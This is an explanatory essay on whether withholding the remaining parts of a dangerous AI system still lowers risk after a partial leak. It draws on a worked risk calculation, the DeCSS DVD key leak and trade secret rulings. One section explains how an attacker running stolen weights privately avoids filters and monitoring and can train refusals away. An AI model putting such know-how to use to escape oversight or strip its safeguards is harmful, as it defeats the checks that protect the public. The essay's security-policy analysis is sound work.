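# Whether withholding the rest of a dangerous AI system still matters after a partial leak

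## What can leak from an AI system, and when the rest is still worth guarding

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant includes a trained model, the software that runs it, the software that connects it to tools and users, and the knowledge its developer used to build it all. These parts are kept in different places and different people handle them, so one can leak without the others. In a partial leak, some of the system's weights, code, data, methods or credentials get out while the rest stays private.

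When part of an AI system leaks, and the system could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, its owner has to decide whether to keep guarding the rest. Doing so costs money, slows research and keeps useful material from honest outsiders. It is justified only if secrecy still lowers the risk of harm, which depends on what leaked, what remains secret, and who wants to combine the two.

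### The parts, and what each is good for

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities. Anyone with the complete set can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, argued that weights deserve protection first. To reproduce the weights of a leading model, an attacker needs chips, data and training methods; the report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An attacker who steals the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, or layout, which may be possible to work out from the weights. The report also argued that weights are more practical to guard, because they fill terabytes and few employees need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture.

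Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware cost for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download). A compressed version needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers, and the uncompressed version needs twelve to handle its longest inputs. Someone with the weights can't use them without such machines, but can rent the machines from a cloud company.

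The code that loads the weights onto chips and turns a prompt into an answer can also leak. Alone, it shows how the developer arranged the model and made it fast, but it produces nothing without weights. It may not even start, because code that depends on a company's private libraries is largely unrunnable elsewhere, as Solaiman and colleagues note. A thief who already has the weights can often infer the model's layout and write a substitute for the original code.

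The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It lets a coding model open files, run tests and keep a to-do list. A harness does nothing without a model, but anyone who has one can attach it to any model they can get, including one available through a monthly subscription.

It is less clear how much a secret harness is worth. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on a software-repair test. The best and worst harnesses were 19.4 percentage points apart when used with the same model, while Anthropic's Claude models were 22.8 points apart when used with the same harness. So the harness can matter almost as much as the model, but it can matter this much without being hard to reproduce. The same researchers built simple versions of five components common in commercial harnesses. These raised two models' scores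 by 7.37 and 6.21 points over a bare-bones harness, which was most of the gain from a full product. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), likewise lists scores of 76.8% with a minimal harness and 77.6% with a fuller one for recent Claude Opus models, though vendors' own tuned setups keep an edge of 2–4%. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three harness settings, one of them open source, on long AI research tasks, and no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035.

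However, a harness tuned to one model may be hard to replace. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Anthropic's own harness and 69.8% in OpenAI's. Someone deliberately building a substitute would presumably do better than this pairing with a rival company's product.

A training recipe is the data, code, settings and know-how needed to train a model of the same quality. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 work, deals with the know-how. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but stolen methods are in some respects worth more because they can be used to build generation after generation of models. To use them, the thief needs enough chips, data and engineering talent, or a buyer who has these. Methods are also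 harder to protect than weights, since a few lines of code or an overheard phone call can be enough to pass one on.

Some safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, while others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, run on the owner's servers. A leaked filter lets someone practice getting past it, but that helps only against a service that uses the same filter. Anyone running stolen weights on their own computer avoids the filter entirely, can train the refusals away, and works where nobody can monitor them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, raises the same concern about models that companies release deliberately.

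Credentials are the passwords, keys and accounts that give access to a system. They let the holder use a model on the owner's machines, or reach the other parts of the system, as long as the owner's servers accept them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used access meant for a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model in limited release. Anthropic can end this kind of access by closing the account, but it has no such control over a file that outsiders have already copied.

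### Two opposed arguments

After part of an AI system leaks, the case for giving up secrecy about the rest depends on whether outsiders can supply the rest themselves. A common argument is that anyone skilled enough to exploit the leaked part can also find or rebuild what is missing, so continued secrecy mostly burdens researchers and defenders. There is some support for this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and RAND states that once a model is public, there is no value in securing particular copies of it. But RAND's statement covers only further copies of what leaked, not parts that are still secret.

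The opposite reaction is that the rest of the system matters more after a leak, because it is the last barrier. Causing harm usually requires several things at once. A method for getting dangerous work out of a model is of little use to attackers who don't have the weights, but once the weights appear online, the method is what they lack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which techniques applied after the main training, and harness techniques, take few resources to use and could let small teams or even individuals strengthen models that are already public.

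In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Brammer (2023) worked with a panel of experts to define seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and concluded that the risk of malicious use grows as access widens. If so, an owner who has lost one part of a system usually still has something worth protecting. However, the ranking rests partly on the panel's judgment and does not show how much risk any single step adds, and a safeguard described as the last barrier may still fail.

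### A worked example

A toy calculation helps to locate the disagreement. The numbers are invented, and the chances are assumed to be independent of one another.

Suppose a harmful use requires the weights, the means to run them, and some special know-how, and a given actor's chances of obtaining these are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4. The risk is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01. If the owner published the know-how, the chance of obtaining it would become 1 and the risk would rise to 0.025, so withholding it lowers the risk by 0.015. If the weights leak, the chance of obtaining them also becomes 1. The table gives the results.

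| Situation | Risk with the know-how withheld | Risk with it published | Saved by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has leaked | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| The weights have leaked | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The weights have leaked, and studying them lifts the chance of having the know-how to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| An equal system, know-how included, is already public | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If w, r and k are the chances that someone has the weights, the means to run them and the know-how, withholding the know-how lowers the chance that they have all three by w × r × (1 − k). The leak makes w twenty times larger, so if r and k stay the same, the value of secrecy also grows twentyfold, from 0.015 to 0.3. This is the last-barrier argument, and its arithmetic is correct. The reply that secrecy is pointless depends on k rising too. Secrecy would be worth less than before the leak only if k rose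 above 0.97. Even at 0.9, it would be worth more than three times as much as before.

Even when the owner keeps the know-how secret, as in the second row, the risk is still twenty times what it was before the leak. The 0.05 reduction in risk may or may not outweigh the drawbacks of secrecy.

Unlike the other rows, the last row covers an actor who has another complete route to the same harm, and guarding this system's know-how does not block that route. The relevant measure is marginal uplift, the extra ability to do harm beyond what people could already get. Developers also apply this measure to planned releases.

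The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an intelligence service that can steal weights very likely has chips and specialists too. In the extreme case, the 5% of actors who can get the weights all have the other two ingredients. The risk before any leak is then 0.05 instead of 0.01, and withholding the know-how does not reduce it, since everyone who can get the weights already has the know-how. Once the weights leak to the whole world, half of all actors can run the model but only 40% have the know-how, so at least 10% of all actors can run it and lack only the know-how. Withholding the know-how from this group starts to matter when the weights leak.

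### Four questions to ask of any leak

Whether the rest is still worth guarding depends on a few facts that the owner can try to find out. These facts are much the same whether what leaked is a model, a trade secret or a DVD decryption key.

The case for guarding the rest of a system depends partly on whether outsiders could rebuild it. Rebuilding means getting an equivalent without stealing it, whether by training, copying the system's behaviour, analysis or rewriting. Outsiders can often rebuild a harness before long. Rebuilding the weights of a leading model is expensive, though less so every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, the same result takes an eighth of the computing power two years later.

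A substitute also doesn't have to be as good as the original. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that using ten times more computing power to answer a question can help as much as using three to ten times more in the initial training. An actor who wants only a few dangerous answers might therefore get them from a weaker public model by letting it work longer.

The owner can sometimes revoke the leaked part, which means making it useless. In the example, revocation lowers the chance of having the leaked part from 1. This works for credentials but not for weights. By 2024, RAND already counted one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. The clear case was Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

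The value of guarding the rest depends on who still lacks it, and a single estimate for all actors hides the most important differences. RAND sorts attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and defines a security level to match each. A state service probably has chips and experts but lacks the weights. Once these are public, hiding the know-how from it may achieve little. An amateur can download the same weights in an afternoon but still lack the hardware and any idea how to get something dangerous out of them, so the know-how remains an obstacle. The actor's purpose matters as well as their skill. Ord points out that when a model is costly to run, stealing the weights saves a would-be competitor little, because the running costs remain. Those costs matter little to someone who wants only a handful of answers about a chemical weapon.

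The value of guarding the rest of a system also depends on whether it is actually secret from the actor in question. On December 5, 2026, Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. That is roughly enough to stop criminal gangs but well short of what it would take to stop a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said the two companies are "not even fully" at level three. If the assessments are right, the rest of a leaked system is withheld from amateurs and criminals, but perhaps not from states.

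The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at formal requirements for the top security level, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for buildings where trained models could run at that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo doubts that the market will lead companies to reach it, because a company bears only a fraction of the damage from a theft and falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. Protecting methods is even more burdensome because they are partly in people's heads. At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresee travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and even living quarters on site.

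Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a method stays valuable to its holder its "shelf life." It ends when something better replaces the method or somebody else discovers it, which can take weeks or years. In the worked example, suppose an attacker's chance of having the know-how rises from 0.4 to 0.9 in the year after the leak, as people study the weights. The saving from secrecy then shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05. Software makers could still have used those months to fix the flaws that the model is good at finding. If they did, the know-how is less useful to an attacker by the time it gets out, a benefit that an owner would miss by looking only at the saving left at the end of the year.

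## DeCSS, 1999: one leaked DVD key exposes the others

In October 1999, a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. It removed the copy protection from DVD films and contained a secret key belonging to one maker of DVD software. Many other companies had their own keys, which had not leaked, but by the end of the month anyone with some programming skill could calculate them from the leaked key and a disc bought in a shop.

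### How CSS worked

Film studios began selling DVDs in early 1997. They feared piracy more than they had with videotape, because people can copy a digital film repeatedly without losing quality. So they adopted the Content Scrambling System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had presented to them in 1996.

CSS scrambled data using a method, called the algorithm, and a number, called the key. Unscrambling the data normally took both, and both were secret. The keys were 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion values.

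Every player had to be able to play every disc, but the designers did not want to put the same key in every player. They solved this with a chain of keys, which Touretzky (2001), in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, explained to a California court:

1. The studio scrambles each film file with a title key.
2. It encrypts the title keys with a disc key.
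3. It encrypts the disc key many times over, once with each manufacturer's player key, and puts all of these encrypted copies on the disc.
4. A player uses its own player key to recover the disc key, uses the disc key to recover the title keys, and uses those to unscramble the film.

A DVD has room for 409 encrypted copies of the disc key. EFF, a digital rights group that helped defend Andrew Bunner when he was sued over DeCSS, described 408 pairs of player keys, one pair per manufacturer, in *Defendant Andrew Bunner's Memo. in Support of Summary Judgment*. Four students at the University of Aarhus examined actual discs and found only 32 different entries, most of them repeated 12 or 13 times. *The Rise and Fall of DVD Encryption* (Schurmann, Andersen and colleagues, 2006) suggests the repeats may have been there in case part of the disc became unreadable.

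Because each company's players used a separate key, the studios could respond to a leaked key by leaving that company's copy of the disc key off all future discs. Its players would then fail on new films, but other companies' players would still work.

### The Xing key

A standalone DVD player keeps its key in a chip, but a software player keeps it on the customer's own computer, where the customer can look for it. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, the security writer Schneier (1999) thought this made a leak inevitable. Manufacturers were supposed to disguise the key, but in his experience such disguises only delayed hackers by a couple of weeks.

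Xing Technology, a subsidiary of RealNetworks, had left its key unencrypted by mistake, according to Wired News articles reprinted in Widescreen Review's *Norwegian 15-Year-Old Breaks The DVD CSS Piracy Protection* (1999). In late September, fifteen-year-old Jon Johansen and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player and found the algorithm and the key.

The California Court of Appeal, in *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), dates the first posting of DeCSS, in machine-readable form, to October 6, 1999. The source code, which shows how the algorithm works, followed on about October 25. The *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* reports that some of the source code got out earlier, and that programmers on a mailing list were checking a copy of the decryption code as early as October 2. Many of them used Linux, a free operating system with no licensed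 DVD player, and wanted to watch films on it. In July, someone had already written on a popular programmers' website that all the parts needed to decode DVDs were available. So the algorithm would probably have become public soon even without DeCSS.

### How one key gave away the rest

Each disc stores several copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. Someone with the Xing key can decrypt one copy to get the disc key. They then have both the encrypted and decrypted disc key for every other manufacturer, and only need to find the player key that turns one into the other.

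The crudest way is to try every possible key. On October 26, a contributor to the mailing list, aaron (1999), calculated in *CSS key generation analysis* that a cheap home computer could test 17 million keys a second and would need at most about 17 hours to find each one. Some wrong keys would also fit, but testing them on a second disc would rule them out.

The cryptographer Frank Stevenson began posting much faster methods the next day. CSS runs two number generators and adds their outputs. Sixteen bits of the key set the first generator and the other 24 set the second. An attacker who knows the total can guess the setting of the first generator, subtract its output, and work out the setting of the second from what is left. This takes at most 65,536 guesses, instead of the 1.1 trillion needed to guess both settings at once. CSS also mixes keys before storing them, but 256 guesses are enough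 to undo the mixing. In his October 30 message *More on CSS*, Stevenson (1999) noted that "a deluge of playerkeys" had appeared on the list shortly after he published this.

Stevenson's last attack did not need a player key. Each disc carries the disc key encrypted with itself, so that a player can check it has the right key. He showed how to work back from this check value to the disc key in about 33 million steps. His paper of November 8, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999), reports that an ordinary computer did this in under 18 seconds. Schurmann and colleagues later rebuilt both of his main attacks and ran them on a newer machine.

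| What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gets | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player key, trying every value | Another player key | Up to 1.1 trillion | Up to about 17 hours in 1999 (aaron) |
| One player key and Stevenson's method | Another player key | About 65,000 | About 0.02 seconds in 2006 (Schurmann and colleagues) |
| Only the disc | The disc key | About 33 million | Under 18 seconds in 1999 (Stevenson), under 2 seconds in 2006 (Schurmann and colleagues) |

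The Aarhus students recovered 61 working player keys from five discs. The Register (1999) reported that Johansen's group had claimed more than 170. That figure is hard to reconcile with 32 different entries on a disc, although more than one key can open the same entry. The exact number matters little because one working key is enough to open a disc.

So the player keys that had not leaked no longer protected anything. In the previous section's worked example, withholding know-how loses its value as the chance that outsiders have it approaches 1. Withholding the remaining DVD keys lost its value in this way in a few days.

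The leaked Xing key exposed the others because every disc on sale contained something computed from the secret keys, and the computation was easy to reverse. With a sound algorithm and much longer keys, someone holding the Xing key could still have decrypted every existing disc, but could not have worked out the other player keys. The owner of a partly leaked AI system can ask whether anything computed from the parts still secret has already reached the public. Nobody can compute a model's weights from its harness, but the model's answers depend on its weights, and anyone with an account can collect those answers.

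### Why dropping the leaked key did not help

The studios stopped using the Xing key, and Touretzky says that players relying on it could not play new films afterwards. If only that key had leaked, this would have protected every film released from then on.

But copiers could switch to another player key. According to an internet newsletter item that Assange (1999) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list on November 1, in *DVD cracks*, the industry would have to disable all the keys to lock the copiers out, which would make every DVD player sold so far useless. By the following summer, more than five million American households owned one. Disabling all the keys would not have protected the discs already sold, and it might not have protected new ones either. Touretzky reports that by 2001, newer programs ignored player keys and calculated the title key directly, in less than a minute.

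### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers had a rule against this kind of design long before DVDs existed. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay safe even when everybody knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow it assume that the enemy will get hold of the design, but they don't have to publish it.

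CSS fails this test badly. Once the algorithm was public, people could open a disc without any player key. Stevenson called CSS further proof that "security through obscurity is an unworkable principle." CSS also fails another requirement on the same list, that users must be able to change the key, because nobody could change the key in a player that had already been sold.

That verdict is right about the design but a little too sweeping about secrecy. The algorithm stayed out of general circulation for more than two and a half years after the first DVDs went on sale, and then a few hobbyists broke it within days of seeing the code. Secrecy apparently kept CSS from being broken sooner, but the studios needed protection that would last as long as the discs did.

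Following Kerckhoffs's principle would not have prevented copying either. The principle assumes that the enemy doesn't have the key, but a DVD customer has it at home, inside the player. Schneier argued that the scheme would have been flawed even with a much stronger cipher, because a computer must hold the unscrambled film in memory to show it. People were already copying DVDs this way before DeCSS, by capturing the picture from the video card while an authorized player decrypted the film. A better cipher would have kept the other manufacturers' keys safe, so dropping the Xing key from new discs would have had some effect, but it would not have stopped a determined person from copying a film.

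### The attempt to recall the program

Lawyers for the film industry learned of DeCSS on October 25 and sent their first demand letters on November 4. By then, Stevenson's method for opening a disc without a player key had been public for at least five days. The lawyers had sent 66 letters by November 23, and about 25 of the targeted sites came down.

Other people were posting copies at the same time. The *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* dates the start of this campaign to about November 5, the day after the first letters went out. On December 27 the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS, sued every site operator it could identify. It told the court that since late October at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries had shown DeCSS or linked to it, and that about 93 still did.

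The association's lawsuit led people to spread the program more widely. The California Court of Appeal describes people handing out diskettes and flyers at the courthouse, wearing T-shirts with parts of the code on the back, and running contests for the best way to spread it. By July 2000, one hacker magazine's website linked to nearly five hundred sites that claimed to offer the program, even though a judge had ordered the magazine to stop posting the program itself.

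Later that year the association said that thousands of sites claimed to have its secrets and that nobody could reasonably expect it to check them all. EFF, which was arguing that no secret was left, quoted this from the association's own answers. In September 2001, Touretzky searched for the source code of a related program. Of the 18 different sites among the first 20 results, nine had a copy and eight more linked to one.

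### What the industry kept

The industry still controlled which players companies could legally sell, because manufacturers needed a license to build one and the license prohibited digital outputs that customers could use for copying. US law also banned the distribution of tools for breaking copy protection, however weak the protection was. Schneier expected legal threats to slow the tools' spread, so that they would survive on hacker sites but never become part of freely shared software such as Linux. He was partly wrong, since by 2001 student groups in France and Sweden were giving away players with decryption built in, though another free player, Xine, left users to find a decryption add-on elsewhere.

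The industry could also still change products it had not yet launched. In December 1999 it delayed DVD-Audio, a new music format, to work on stronger copy protection than CSS.

Copying was still a nuisance for ordinary customers. A federal court in New York described the process in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). The studios' expert decrypted a film in 20 to 45 minutes, which left a file of several gigabytes. A free program could shrink the file to fit on a recordable CD, but the expert then needed 10 to 20 hours to match the sound to the picture again. Sending the compressed film over a standard home modem would have taken more than a day, even at top speed.

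Early sales figures do not support the association's warning to the California court that piracy with DeCSS would be "fatal to the DVD video format." In July 2000, nine months after the leak, a studio witness told the United States District Court (2000) that disc sales were "quite robust." About five million American homes had a player, and the witness expected ten million by the end of the year. The testimony is fairly strong evidence because it came from the side that wanted to show harm. But the format was new and growing fast, and nobody knows how many discs the studios would have sold without DeCSS.

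The evidence on copying is weaker. The studios admitted that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. But their expert easily found a stranger in a chat room who would trade a copy of *The Matrix*, and advertisements for decrypted films first appeared in large numbers in late 1999, after DeCSS came out. That timing is consistent with DeCSS being a cause, although other copying tools were also available. The New York court compared releasing DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a newspaper, which forces the bank to change the lock even if no one robs it. The court expected the harm to multiply as home internet connections got faster.

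## Trade secret law: what stays protected after a leak

The film industry went to court over the DeCSS program in California and New York. In each case, the people who had posted it argued that an order against them would be pointless because copies were already widespread. The New York judge rejected this argument in 2000, but a California appeals court accepted a version of it in 2004.

The California case was about trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Someone who obtains it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality, is liable to the owner. So is someone who passes it on and knows, or should know, that it was obtained this way. But discovering the same information independently, or by taking apart a product one has bought, does not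 in itself break this law. Judges have often had to decide what an owner can still protect after some of the information gets out.

### DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner

Andrew Bunner read about DeCSS on a programmers' website around October 26, 1999, and put its source code on his own site. He said he wanted other programmers to improve it so that Linux users could play DVDs. The DVD Copy Control Association sued him and many others two months later. It argued that Bunner should have known someone else had obtained the key improperly, but did not accuse him of extracting it himself.

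In January 2000 the trial judge, William Elfving, issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a trial settles the matter. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association v. Andrew Bunner* (2001), the order barred the defendants from posting DeCSS, the keys, the algorithm or anything derived from them. They could still discuss and criticize CSS and link to other sites that had the program. Elfving thought that removing the files would do the defendants very little harm, while the association could permanently lose its trade secret. He expected the order to be hard to enforce but didn't think this was a reason to refuse it.

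Bunner argued that there was no secret left, since the whole world had seen it. Elfving worried that accepting this argument would give thieves a reason to protect themselves by posting what they had taken "as quickly as possible and as widely as possible."

The Court of Appeal reversed the injunction in 2001 because it restricted speech before any trial. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that such an injunction was compatible with free speech if the trade secret claim behind it was sound, and sent the case back for the lower court to check whether it was. By then the association wanted to drop the case, but the Court of Appeal refused because the same issues could easily come up again. In February 2004 it ruled that the evidence did not justify the injunction.

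The judges said that a trade secret can survive being posted online if the posting is so obscure or short-lived that the information never becomes generally known to "the relevant people," meaning competitors and others who could profit from it. The first posting of DeCSS, however, reached "an eager audience" that quickly republished it. Programmers had been discussing how to unlock DVDs since July, and news sites reported in early November that readers could download the program. The association sued more than seven weeks later. It couldn't show when Bunner had posted his copy, so it couldn't show that the information was still secret when he did.

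The California Court of Appeal also thought the association's theory would make far too many people liable. In a well-publicized case, anyone who hears about the secret also hears that somebody allegedly stole it, so members of the public could break the law just by telling each other about it. The judges answered Elfving's worry by pointing out that a wrongdoer who avoids a preliminary injunction can still lose at trial. This answer is weak when nobody knows who the wrongdoer is, and the judges admitted as much by quoting another judge's concern that an anonymous or penniless person could permanently destroy a valuable secret and leave the owner with nobody to sue.

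### One more copy

To get a preliminary injunction, the association also had to show that it would suffer harm without one. The judges found no evidence that the postings it wanted to stop would cause "more or different harm" than the general spread of the program. This is close to a test of marginal uplift, since the judges considered what further copies would add to what the public could already get. If 93 web pages offer the same file, people can still get it after one page is removed.

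But the harm in question was the association's own loss, not danger to the public, and the association had to prove it. The judges applied an especially strict standard because the order restricted speech, and they stressed that they were not deciding who would win at trial. An AI developer with no good evidence either way might reasonably reverse the burden of proof and keep a dangerous file private until someone shows that releasing it is harmless.

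The reasoning also applies only to information that is already public. The 2001 ruling identified the secret at issue as one of about 400 keys, which suggests that the law could have protected the others separately. But Frank Stevenson's work undermined that protection. He told the trial court in a written statement that anyone could derive the keys from a DVD alone. Working something out from a product you own is not in itself improper, so the association would have had trouble stopping people who did this, even if it had never lost the Xing key.

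### The same objection in New York

In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, eight film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. Shawn Reimerdes and Roman Kazan settled before the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York issued its final judgment. The remaining defendants were Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, and his company.

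Corley's lawyers compared an injunction to locking the barn door after the horse has gone. Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that this possibility troubled him, but granted the injunction anyway. He reasoned that if wide copying were a defense, people facing a lawsuit would be well advised to get others to break the law too. He also thought a court should concentrate on the person in front of it, since someone who threatens to burn a pasture can't defend himself by pointing out that a wildfire is already heading towards it.

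Kaplan went further than Elfving and banned links to the program as well. To limit the effect on ordinary websites, he required clear evidence that the person posting a link knew it led to the program, knew that the program was an illegal tool, and wanted to spread it. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2001.

The two results can be reconciled because only the trade secret claim depends on secrecy. That claim fails once the information is no longer secret, but under the copyright law, distributing the tool is illegal no matter how many other people distribute it. Wide copying therefore affected only how effective an order would be in the copyright case, and Kaplan did not require it to be very effective.

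In practice, Corley's lawyers were largely right. A year after the ruling, Touretzky could still find the source code of a related decryption program with an ordinary web search. The ban may have discouraged people from posting the next such tool, but neither court had a way to measure that.

The argument about incentives applies to AI developers too. If a company were known to publish the rest of a system whenever part of it leaked, employees or hackers who wanted the system to be open would have a reason to leak part of it. Calculating the marginal harm of one leak would miss this incentive. How much the incentive matters depends on who the likely leakers are. As the California judges noted, the typical defendant in a trade secret case is a competitor, who wants to keep the stolen information away from everyone else. If the owner published the rest, such a thief would gain at most the missing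 pieces.

### When only part of the information is out

By the time of the Bunner lawsuit, practically anyone who wanted DeCSS could get it. Many leaks spread far less widely. In February 2004, parts of the source code for Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared on the internet. William Genovese, who had not stolen the code, offered to sell a copy on his website and told readers they could probably find it elsewhere if they looked hard. An investigator working for Microsoft bought a copy for $20, and an undercover agent bought another a few months later. Prosecutors charged Genovese under the federal law against trade secret theft.

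Genovese argued that he had every reason to think the code was public because he had found it online. In 2005 the federal judge William Pauley, in *United States of America v. William P. Genovese, Jr*, refused to dismiss the charge. The law requires that the information not be "generally known," which is less strict than requiring absolute secrecy. An accidental, temporary or illegal release does not end protection unless the information becomes generally known or easy to obtain by proper means. Genovese's remark about looking hard, and his charging for the code, suggested that he knew it was scarce.

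The lawyer Jennifer Granick, then at Stanford, was shocked that prosecutors had brought the case. In a news story circulated on the mailing list Information Security News, she doubted whether information could remain a trade secret once anyone with an internet connection could get it, and said that civil courts disagreed about this. The ruling doesn't fully resolve that doubt, because Pauley had to assume at that stage that the prosecutors' allegations were true. He decided only that leaked code *could* still be secret. The $20 sales are also poor evidence of scarcity, since both buyers described in the ruling were investigators. Genovese later admitted selling the code and received two years in prison, according to the legal news service Out-Law, so no jury had to decide whether it was still a secret.

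Together, the Windows and DVD rulings suggest that legal action can still protect the leaked part itself after it is first posted but before it becomes generally available. With DeCSS, that period lasted a few weeks at most.

The parts that have not leaked have firmer protection. Tewari De-Ox Systems explained its method of packing meat without oxygen, which makes the meat keep longer, in confidence to a meat processor, Mountain States/Rosen, and later accused the processor of using it. A trial judge dismissed the trade secret claim because Tewari had described its technology in a published patent application. In 2011 a federal appeals court agreed that nothing in the application was still secret, but it revived the claim for details the application had left out. It added that a combination can be a secret even when every element is public, as long as the combination itself is not known and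 gives its owner an advantage.

Protecting the unleaked part of a trade secret is the nearest legal equivalent to guarding the rest of an AI system after a partial leak. The owner doesn't lose protection for the remaining details just because a competitor now has most of the others. But the claim to those details is weaker if a skilled person could easily work them out, which may be true of many of them after a large leak.

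In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), Compulife ran a database of life insurance prices that anyone could see in small amounts by requesting free quotes on its website. Competitors hired a hacker whose program requested more than 43 million quotes in four days. The trial judge thought this could not be trade secret theft because each quote was public. A federal appeals court disagreed. Compulife had let the public look up as many quotes as a person reasonably could, but no person could have collected that many by hand, and copying enough of them might amount to taking the secret database. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had taken it.

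### People who already used the secret

Someone who takes a trade secret remains liable after it is published. In *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), a company had used another firm's secrets to build a storage system for the US Navy, and the secrets later became public. The court accepted that everyone else might then be free to use them, but held that the company was still liable for what it had done. The California judges did not dispute this, and said that making a wrongdoer pay for past use is different from ordering people to keep quiet about something everyone knows.

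A court can also take away the head start someone gained by stealing a secret before it became public. If they stole it a year earlier, they have had an extra year to build products with it. The Restatement, a summary of American law that judges often rely on, says that a court may then temporarily stop them from using the information, even though everyone else is free to use it. Courts usually avoid extending the ban once the advantage is gone, because that would only punish the person who took the secret.

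For example, in *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), former employees of Minnesota Mining (now 3M) had used its secrets to build a competing precision tape recorder. An appeals court upheld a two-year ban, which was meant to match the time honest competitors would need to build a similar machine after studying 3M's. The judges were in effect estimating how long rebuilding would take, and an AI developer has to make the same kind of estimate when it considers how long secrecy can delay others.

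### The files from Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, tested some of these rules in a case about AI trade secrets. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centers. From spring 2022 he copied material from internal documents into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Meanwhile he was founding a startup in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers.

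The prosecutors concentrated on 105 documents, in seven groups, about how Google designs, builds and connects the chips that train its models. In the terms used earlier, Ding took some of a training recipe but no weights.

His defense was essentially that Google had already disclosed much of the technology and that the rest was useless in isolation. His lawyer told the jury that Google's patents described much of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She compared each document to a single piece of a complex puzzle and said the real value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on equipment. The defense also criticized Google's precautions, noting that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice.

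Prosecutors replied that the documents would give Ding a head start. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), they cited expert testimony that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to develop.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government," according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. On September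 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000.

The jury found that Google still had trade secrets despite published patents and wide access inside the company. The verdict shows that an AI company can win such a case when outsiders already know part of the technology. But juries don't explain their verdicts, and this one doesn't establish how much of a system can become public before the rest loses protection.

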